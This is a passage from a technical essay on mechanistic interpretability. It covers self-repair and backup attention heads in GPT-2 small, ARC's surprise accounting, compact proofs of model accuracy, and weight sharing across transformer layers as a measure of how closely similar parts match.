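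(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads).

The two negative heads account for 39%. Once the name movers stop writing "Mary", these heads have less to suppress.

Neither negative head is a sign-reversed copy of a name mover. A name mover attends to the name that the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed, whereas a negative head attends to whatever the model is about to repeat. The negative heads therefore need their own description, but an explanation of the intact model has to include it anyway because they are active there. That description already implies that their effect will weaken when the name movers are removed, so this part of the self-repair adds nothing further to the explanation's length.

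When the name movers write a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. Attention from a negative head lowers the name's logit, while attention from a backup raises it. Removing the name movers reverses both changes in attention, which raises the logit of the right answer.

The two kinds of head also respond to different cues. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. McDougall and colleagues removed Mary's direction from the name movers' output before it reached the later heads' queries, and most of the backups hardly changed. Those backups must be reacting to something else the name movers write. A full description of a backup would have to include this cue, which a description of how to copy a name leaves out.

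### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues guess that dropout produced the backup heads. If it did, the backups are more likely to be copies, because training the network to work without its name movers thousands of times would have favored close substitutes for them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from a different prompt.

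For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused the heads in layer 20 to contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

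Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also helped by lowering it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The MLPs supplied more of the response when the ablation was deeper in the network, and almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

This shows that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say that it also disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout might still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour robust networks much as dropout does, but they stress that this is a conjecture.

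They also give a toy model that separates the two kinds of compensation. A component receives an input u and normally passes it on, so its output z equals u. A later component adds a term f:

output = z + f(z, u).

For self-repair, f is 0 if z = u, and u otherwise. The later component does nothing while the first one works and does the same job if the first one fails, so it is a true backup copy. For erasure, f = −z, so the later component cancels whatever the first one writes. In both cases, ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged.

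The experiments on the Chinchilla model replaced whole layers, each of which contains many heads. They show that layer 20 makes up for part of layer 18's effect on one logit, but they don't show that any head in layer 20 runs the same algorithm as a head in layer 18.

### Rescaling and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define the self-repair of a head as

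change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. In models of several families and sizes, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was seldom complete. The amount for a single head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

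One cause of self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything still in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the change in the logit is

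(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

As a made-up example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The first term offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its mean output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication. Their summary instead gives "possibly 30%" as a share of the repair, which would be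 a smaller amount wherever the repair is incomplete.

Rescaling adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, because one statement about the normalisation step covers every head in the model. Rescaling may also account for some of the added influence of heads 9.0 and 9.7.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLPs' part in self-repair to individual neurons. In the final MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of head 10.11 was usually an erasure neuron, one that had been suppressing the correct token and now suppressed it less. A few such neurons can have a large effect. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.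 Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

Some of the best evidence that the backups are copies comes from the same paper. Rushing and Nanda found that on general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names too. So the backups can move names and respond to the same cue, but this doesn't show that they match the name movers in every case.

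The iterative inference hypothesis is a speculative account of why a backup head might take over when another head is ablated. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a name needs moving. The first head able to move the name does so and writes a signal that the move is done, which keeps later heads from moving it again. If the first head is ablated, the original signal remains in the residual stream and a later head moves the name.

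If this is right, a backup could be a very close copy. The same weights would produce a primary head in one layer and a backup in the next, and the explanation would only need to add the backup's location. But the hypothesis only partly fits GPT-2 small. Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as four of the backups, and backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the other two name movers, so these backups cannot be responding to the output of the name movers in their own layer. Rushing and Nanda also note that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to self-repair.

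### A dose instead of a removal

An ablation compares two states of a model, with a component and without it. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that changes steadily with its input, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually.

They asked four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion weights) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. For each statement, let m be the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. They set the core to

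m − (λ/2) × Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation. At 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite statement.

At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later component by giving it the activation it would have on the other statement and recording how much support the right verdict lost. They found that

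E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each component. (They call this an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero.) If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

In the Mistral model, one neuron is a counterweight that can look like a backup. Its fitted values are about −0.39 for "own" and −0.40 for γ. At the normal dose it contributes −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. It contributes −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about 0 at −1. Someone who measured only the normal dose and −1 would see its contribution rise by 0.8 when the core failed, although the neuron had only stopped counting against the right verdict.

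Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core could affect, mostly single neurons but also some directions inside attention heads. They count 68 as following the law, of which 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

A component counted toward the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, whether or not a straight line was the best fit. The evidence that the response is linear comes from two intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve with a quadratic term predicted those doses better, so the response is smooth but only roughly straight, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth,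 so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for networks in general.

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether normalisation could explain the changes, using one prominent neuron in each of three models. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. At high doses, all three neurons' contributions also switched from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is compatible with this bound, because removing a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas replacing one signal with another need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their bound does not apply to removals.

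### The backups on the dose scale

The same experiment on GPT-2 small used 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged and treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, about seven times the next steepest. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response.

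The seven heads include four of Wang and colleagues' eight backups. The other three are 10.7; 10.0, a name mover; and 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup although it is not on the original list. Comparing the seven heads' slopes with their original descriptions gives an unexpected result.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Slope (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | Cannot respond (same layer as the core) |
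| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | −0.004, not reliably different from 0 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | −0.012, not reliably different from 0 |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.127 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | Cannot respond (same layer as the core) |

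The core can affect six of the backups. The three that resemble name movers (10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) respond weakly or not at all, and the two that respond most behave differently from name movers. On this evidence, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 are better described as weak name movers that are always on than as dormant substitutes.

The two near-zero slopes may not be robust. One of them belongs to head 10.6, which tripled its direct contribution in Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation experiments once the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten heads have reliable slopes under the measuring convention of their true-or-false experiments.

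### What would separate the two readings

The dispute is over how a backup responds when the name movers' signal falls slightly. If the backup is a counterweight, its contribution should change immediately and in proportion to the fall. If it is dormant, its contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, and then rise. McGrath and colleagues' toy model has the same contrast between erasure, which changes linearly with z, and self-repair, which acts as a switch.

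Ahmad and colleagues found lines, but their design could hide switches in two ways, one of which is averaging. Each point on their lines is a mean over hundreds of pairs, so the mean could rise smoothly even if a head switched on at a different dose for each sentence. Curves for single sentences would reveal this.

The other concerns what the dose changes, which in GPT-2 small is the name that the core's output favours. At a dose of 0 the output is halfway between the two names, so the core is still writing information about names. A backup that takes over only when the name movers have no output might not do so at any dose. Removing the name movers does stop their output, which could explain why head 10.6 responded to removal and not to the dose.

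A better test would gradually reduce the name movers' output to an uninformative value, one sentence at a time, while holding the normalisation factor fixed. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component would be an exception to their account if it had almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and say their results do not rule it out.

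Even a clear result would show only when a backup acts, but whether it is a copy depends on what it does. Name mover 10.0 writes the right name in the intact model, yet Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight because its slope is negative (−0.055). A negative slope can mean either that a head opposes the answer and is now opposing it less, or that it supports the answer and the core was suppressing it. Only a head of the second kind can be a copy of a name mover.

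The outcome would still affect the length of an explanation that has to cover ablations. If the linear relationships hold, the explanation needs one more number for each backup, its slope. For a dormant backup, it needs a threshold and a description of the backup's cue, which might be much longer.

### Induction heads that all work at once

Some redundant heads are active and do not oppose one another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied such heads in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then saw one of them again and had to give its label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look back for the matching character and copy its label, which is what induction heads do.

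The trained model was right 99.99% of the time. All eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head left on. Removing only that head lowered the full model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference.

The eight heads add their outputs together, and the seven weaker ones can jointly replace the strongest. Removing the heads one at a time would suggest that those seven do nothing. The addition is hard to see in accuracy, which cannot rise much above 98%, but a logit can keep growing as heads are added. The same group of heads can therefore look like an OR gate when scored by accuracy and like an ADDER gate when scored by a logit.

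Singh and colleagues trained the model without dropout, so dropout did not cause this redundancy. When they trained it with only one second-layer head switched on, each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. They suggest that the network uses its spare capacity to learn faster. If so, the redundant heads may be left over from training rather than a protection against other heads failing.

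These heads are more plausibly copies than the backups in GPT-2 small. They are active at the same time, each can learn the whole task, and they all match and copy. They differ in strength, so a description could state the algorithm once, then list each head's location, strength, and any deviations in its weights beyond the tolerance. It may also need to describe their inputs, because three heads in the first layer supply the information they match on, and the connections between the two groups are many-to-many.

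### Different cues for different sentences

Two heads may also run the same algorithm on some sentences but not on others. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head in the trace, their method finds which earlier components caused it to attend to a particular token, and through which signals. It removes candidate signals, starting with the most influential, until the attention to that token falls below a threshold. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections, where each node is a component at one token position.

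The circuits fell into clear groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended strongly on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" led to different circuits. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different groups, and Franco and colleagues conclude that the models have distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. Across four languages, the components were largely the same, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

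Wang and colleagues used sentences with both orders of the names, and they averaged over the two orders when describing the backup heads. A head that attends equally to both names on average might follow one cue in half of the sentences and another in the rest. Two heads might also match on one kind of sentence and differ on another. Anyone claiming that one head is a copy of another therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers.

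The final step, copying the name, may be less affected. The mechanisms differ in how the model identifies the name, but "copy the name that the incoming signal points to" could describe the name movers in every group. An explanation could then describe the copying once, but it would have to describe the signals separately for each group of sentences. Comparing the algorithm step by step gives more chances to reuse a description than comparing whole circuits.

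### Four kinds of redundancy

In experiments, models have kept working after an ablation in at least four ways. The shares that researchers have measured for each way cannot be added together, because a single head can be involved in more than one and the measurements come from different models and use different definitions.

| Kind | Example | What happens when the primary heads are ablated | Is it a copy? |
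|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Singh and colleagues' induction heads | The remaining heads keep doing the same job, and their outputs are often enough | Yes, with differences in strength and possibly in weights |
| Dormant backups | Possibly head 10.6 in GPT-2 small | A head starts doing the job, or does much more of it | Yes, if it runs the same algorithm, but its cue for acting needs describing too |
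| Counterweights that oppose the answer | Head 10.7 and the erasure neurons | The component pushes against the answer less | No, it has a different job, which it already does in the intact model |
| Rescaling | The final layer normalisation | Everything left in the residual stream counts for more | No, it is a fixed step in the model that affects every component |

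## What it costs to show that two parts match

A template code can describe the second of two identical parts in a few bits, but someone first has to discover that the parts are identical. For the backup heads in GPT-2 small, whether they match is still in dispute after years of experiments. Description length doesn't count this work, because a description only has to reproduce the network. Surprise accounting, which counts bits, and compact proofs, which count computation, both include some of it.

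### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Surprise accounting comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks that a computer can use, even if no person could follow them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

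An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation includes but does not account for. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The upper half feeds the eight inputs through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The lower half does the same with its own seven gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

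| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that came up heads, so each adds one bit of surprise. We first observe that the final gate is an OR, which adds one bit to the explanation because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to about 0.415 bits.

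The second observation compares the halves wire by wire. In the first layer, whenever a wire in one half has a NOT gate, the matching wire in the other half has none. In later layers, either both matching wires have one or neither does. The observation takes one bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires. The two halves now have a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%.

Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, at one bit each. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One of the two outputs is therefore always TRUE, which makes their OR always TRUE.

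In this circuit, a partial match between the halves explains almost nothing. The 15 bits used for the NOT gates lower the total by less than a tenth of a bit, while the last seven bits remove the remaining 91 bits.

### One bit for every match

The surprise of the explanation grows with the size of the copy. If each half is a tree of G gates, the full match takes G bits for the pairs of gates, 2G + 1 for the pairs of wires and one for the final OR, or 3G + 2 in total. Seven gates give 23 bits, and 1,023 gates would give 3,071. Even the larger total is far less than the surprise without an explanation, which would be one bit for each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ input combinations of a circuit with 1,024 inputs.

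Now compare a program that prints the circuit. By my count of the gates and wires, the circuit involves 45 two-way choices: 21 in each half and three at the final gate. The program can state 22 of these and get the other 23 from a fixed instruction such as "negate, repeat and join with an OR". This instruction stays the same length however large the halves are. (For a circuit this small, the instruction may well be longer than the 23 bits it replaces.)

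The two measures count different parts of the same circuit. The program has to specify the gates in the upper half, and then the lower half adds almost nothing. ARC's explanation doesn't specify the upper half's gates, since the argument works for any of them, but it adds a bit for every correspondence. Surprise accounting adds the same 23 bits that the instruction saves. In general, a match that saves b bits of description has roughly a 2⁻ᵇ probability of occurring by chance, which is a surprise of b bits.

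For a name mover head in GPT-2 small at 8 bits per weight, an exact copy would save about 1.57 million bits of description, so by this reasoning the match would carry the same number of bits of surprise. A copy with a correlation of 0.99 would save about 0.55 million bits and carry that much surprise. Closer copies are therefore shorter to describe but more surprising to find. These figures assume that weights are unrelated by default and that the explanation relies on every weight matching. An explanation that needs only a looser resemblance between the heads would involve fewer coincidences.

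The measures disagree because description length measures the information needed to specify the circuit, while surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and measures an explanation of why it behaves as it does. The shortest description of the behaviour alone would be "output TRUE", which doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates never outputs FALSE.

### Knowing the cause of the copying

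ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Someone who drew random circuits until all 23 choices matched would need about 8.4 million attempts on average, which corresponds to 23 bits of optimization.

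But a person who knew in advance that the author had copied the upper half would not find the matches surprising, because that one fact would account for every pair. The explanation would only need to state it, so the length a copy adds would no longer grow with the copy's size, just as in the printing program. ARC doesn't work through this case, but the conclusion seems to follow from the definition of surprise.

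Some neural networks have such a cause by design. A convolutional network, a common type of image recogniser, is coded to apply the same weights at every position in an image, so nobody needs to check the positions one by one. The backup heads have no cause of this kind. Even if dropout produced them, it would only make a resemblance more likely. If, for example, a known cause gave each of the 22 pairs in ARC's circuit a 90% chance of matching, each match would add 0.15 bits instead of one, and the whole explanation would come to about 4.3 bits.

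Most mechanisms in a trained network come from something in training. A researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program and a random seed specify the whole network, since the program only has to contain the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. However, someone would have to rerun the training to use this description. The researcher suggests that a useful account might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

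ARC also hopes to record structure as training adds it to the weights, partly because it could in theory be hidden in the finished weights. For copies, this would mean observing why two heads come to resemble each other instead of comparing them afterwards. The idea is at an early stage, and the same researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

### Parts that match only in function

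The halves of ARC's circuit correspond gate by gate, so the match is easy to check once someone has spotted it. But two circuits can also compute the same function with entirely different gates. Showing that they match then requires showing that a third circuit, which outputs TRUE exactly when the two agree, always outputs TRUE. No known method does this quickly for every circuit.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that surprising properties of circuits have short explanations. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's version concerns circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random scrambling would have this property with probability about e^(−2ⁿ).

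The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint of moderate length, but that rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. The program may wrongly accept some of the other 1%. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Whether that equality holds is a famous open question, and if it does, every such property has a short proof.

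If the conjecture is right and extends to networks, two heads that always agree should have a short explanation of why they agree, even if their weights look unrelated. But the conjecture is about whether a hint exists, and finding the hint could still be very hard. ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense.

### Explanations as proofs

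A compact proof measures an explanation by the computation needed to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The head attends far more strongly to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to.

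Each proof consists of a program that reads the model's weights and outputs a number, and an argument that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
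| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention and the direct path from input to output more crudely | 2 million | 28.3% |

The shorter proofs need more understanding of the model, and they guarantee less. Several works treat this tradeoff as a test of explanations in general. For example, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to assess both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

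The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. In these models, the matrix that determines attention has one dominant direction, about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the matrix with that direction causes only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

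These models have only one head, so they contain no copied heads, but near-copies would raise the same problem. A description with a tolerance can leave out small deviations, but a proof has to bound their effect. If 100 near-copies each differ from the template by enough to change a logit by up to 0.01, the logit could change by 1 in the worst case, although independent errors would typically add up to 0.1 or less.

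An exact copy would be much easier to handle. The prover could analyse the first head and then confirm that the second has the same weights, which takes 196,608 comparisons for a head of GPT-2 small. This is far less work than a new analysis, but the number of comparisons grows with the size of the copy, as the surprise does in ARC's circuit.

ARC thinks such guarantees will not work for large networks because proving that errors do not reinforce each other is too hard. It proposes heuristic explanations instead, which assume that errors are unrelated until someone points out a reason to think otherwise. On the same task of finding the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they are not guarantees. Assuming unrelated errors may also be a poor default for copies, since similar parts could err in the same direction.

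### Many neurons, one integral

The best example of a compact proof that covers many similar parts comes from modular addition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but they had treated the MLP's 512 neurons as a black box and checked their outputs on every input.

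Yip and colleagues found that nearly all of the neurons follow one pattern. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ. Apart from a common factor, it adds to the logit of a possible answer c an amount proportional to

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ),

where k is the frequency in suitable units and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons at a given frequency differ mainly in φ and in how strongly they contribute, and their angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Their sum therefore approximates an integral over all angles, which equals

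⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the right answer. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. Its weights determine the rectangle's width, and its angle determines where to measure the height.

This explanation describes the mechanism once and gives an angle and a width for each neuron. It also leads to a proof. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its angle. Adding up these errors, and allowing for small departures from the pattern in the angles, gives an error bound that holds for every input. The work is proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on the 3,481 pairs of numbers.

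For the four frequencies in their main model, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where any bound below 1 is informative. The actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because they have no quick way to account for errors that cancel, such as when a gap between two rectangles is next to an overlap between two others. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models fitted the integral closely, with a median bound of 0.40.

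In this case, more near-copies would make the explanation more accurate. By a rough calculation from the slope limit, n evenly spaced rectangles have a total error of at most 2π²/n, so doubling the number of neurons halves the bound but also doubles the work of checking them. An exact duplicate at the same angle would add work without improving the bound, because it only splits one rectangle into two.

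Some of the departures from the pattern help the network find the right answer. The integral leaves out a factor that multiplies all the logits at a given frequency. For some pairs of numbers this factor is close to zero, which makes the right answer hard to pick out. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and Yip and colleagues show that this response favours the right answer in exactly those cases. A template that kept only the main frequency would capture over 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs but miss this weaker response, which the network uses.

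### When the match fails

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison between a network and its template explicit. The networks it studies combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A checking program uses the explanation to build an idealized network in which every neuron follows the pattern exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it on one input is enough to determine its accuracy on all 14,400. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized network's.

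The real networks often have several neurons for the same role, scaled so that their contributions add up to the same total for every role. The idealized network needs only that total, but the checking program still has to read every neuron, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Of the 100 networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that in many of the failures, the neurons did not match as the explanation assumed. In some networks, neurons differed in a quantity that they should all have shared, and in others, some roles had no neuron.

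An earlier explanation of the same networks gave no useful guarantee for any of them, even though interventions on the neurons had seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. Interventions can therefore suggest that parts match when they do not. A failed proof is also only weak evidence against a match, since its bounds may be cruder than necessary.

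Compact proofs have not yet reached whole language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes the activations of several layers at once. The error after each layer is at most

K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of 12 layers, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. In a language model with 33 million weights, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the full model.

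Part of the new error arises when several dictionary features affect the same neuron. On average, the largest feature accounted for about 30% of the total. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in the dictionary's accuracy. Better dictionaries can therefore shrink the error terms, but so far they haven't shrunk them enough.

### The same on which inputs?

The halves of ARC's circuit are opposites on every possible input. Claims about attention heads usually cover much less. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only some of the training data or part of what the model does.

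Researchers train simpler networks to stand in for parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) define a stand-in as matching the original within δ over a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, each number in its output is within δ of the corresponding number in the original's output. Their sets cover the internal states produced by replacing a sentence's words with synonyms, along with the states in between.

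The test for a match runs the original and the stand-in side by side, subtracts one output from the other, and bounds the largest difference in two ways. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound, and a verification program proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the poorer match there is real and not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one stand-in to take the verifier's bounds into account cut the proven upper bound by about 90%.

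Ladner and Althoff's subtraction would also work for two heads that receive the same input, though they do not compare heads. Enlarging the set of inputs cannot reduce the largest difference between the heads, so two heads that are copies on one task may not be copies when the explanation must also cover another task. An explanation of the indirect object task could then use a single template for both heads, while an explanation of the whole model would have to add their deviations from it.

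The set of inputs also determines how a researcher can show that two heads match. Wang and colleagues' 15 sentence templates, with 100 names and with the places and objects held fixed, give 148,500 sentences, few enough to run them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A researcher could not run all of those, and would have to argue from the weights to make a claim about them all.

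## How far trained networks shrink when similar parts share a description

How much a template code shortens the description of a copy depends on how closely the parts of a trained network resemble each other. The illustration of the template code used made-up correlations, but engineers trying to shrink models have measured something close to the real figure. A method that stores one description for several layers, plus a correction for each layer, is a working template code.

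Most of these experiments share weights between whole layers, because that saves the most memory. Early designs reused a single layer at every depth. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) notes that this can limit what each depth does, and that later methods therefore let the layers differ somewhat.

### Three ways for layers to share weights

*Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (Bae, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) starts from Google's Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. The modified model stores nine layers and runs through them twice, so layers 1 and 10 share a template, layers 2 and 11 share another, and so on. On each pass, the model adds a separate correction to every shared weight matrix. Each correction is a product of two thin matrices, so it has low rank and takes few numbers to store. The two passes use identical weights when the corrections have rank 0, and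 full-rank corrections can restore the original layers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Basis Sharing*, place the matching matrices of neighbouring layers side by side and look for a small set of directions that can approximately reconstruct all of them. The layers share these directions, and each layer keeps its own coefficients for combining them.

Zhussip, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *Share Your Attention*, share whole matrices. Their dictionary contains S matrices D₁ to D_S, and the query matrix of layer l is a weighted sum of them:

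W_l = c_l1 D₁ + c_l2 D₂ + … + c_lS D_S.

Each layer needs only S coefficients of its own, so L layers together need about S/L times as many weights as before. The keys, values and outputs have their own dictionaries.

| Model and method | Weights removed | Performance without and with sharing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, nine layers used twice | 50% | Accuracy 60.1% and 51.7% | 15 billion further tokens |
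| Gemma 2B, the same with rank-512 corrections | 20% | Accuracy 58.6% and 58.4% | 60 billion further tokens |
| Model with 729 million weights, dictionary | 67% of attention weights | Accuracy 42.1% and 41.3% | From scratch |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary and corrections | 20% of attention weights | Accuracy 70.9% and 70.1% | None |
| LLaMA-7B, shared directions | 20% | Perplexity 5.68 and 7.74 | None |

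The accuracies are averages over seven or eight standard tests, and the Gemma percentages exclude the weights that handle the vocabulary. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

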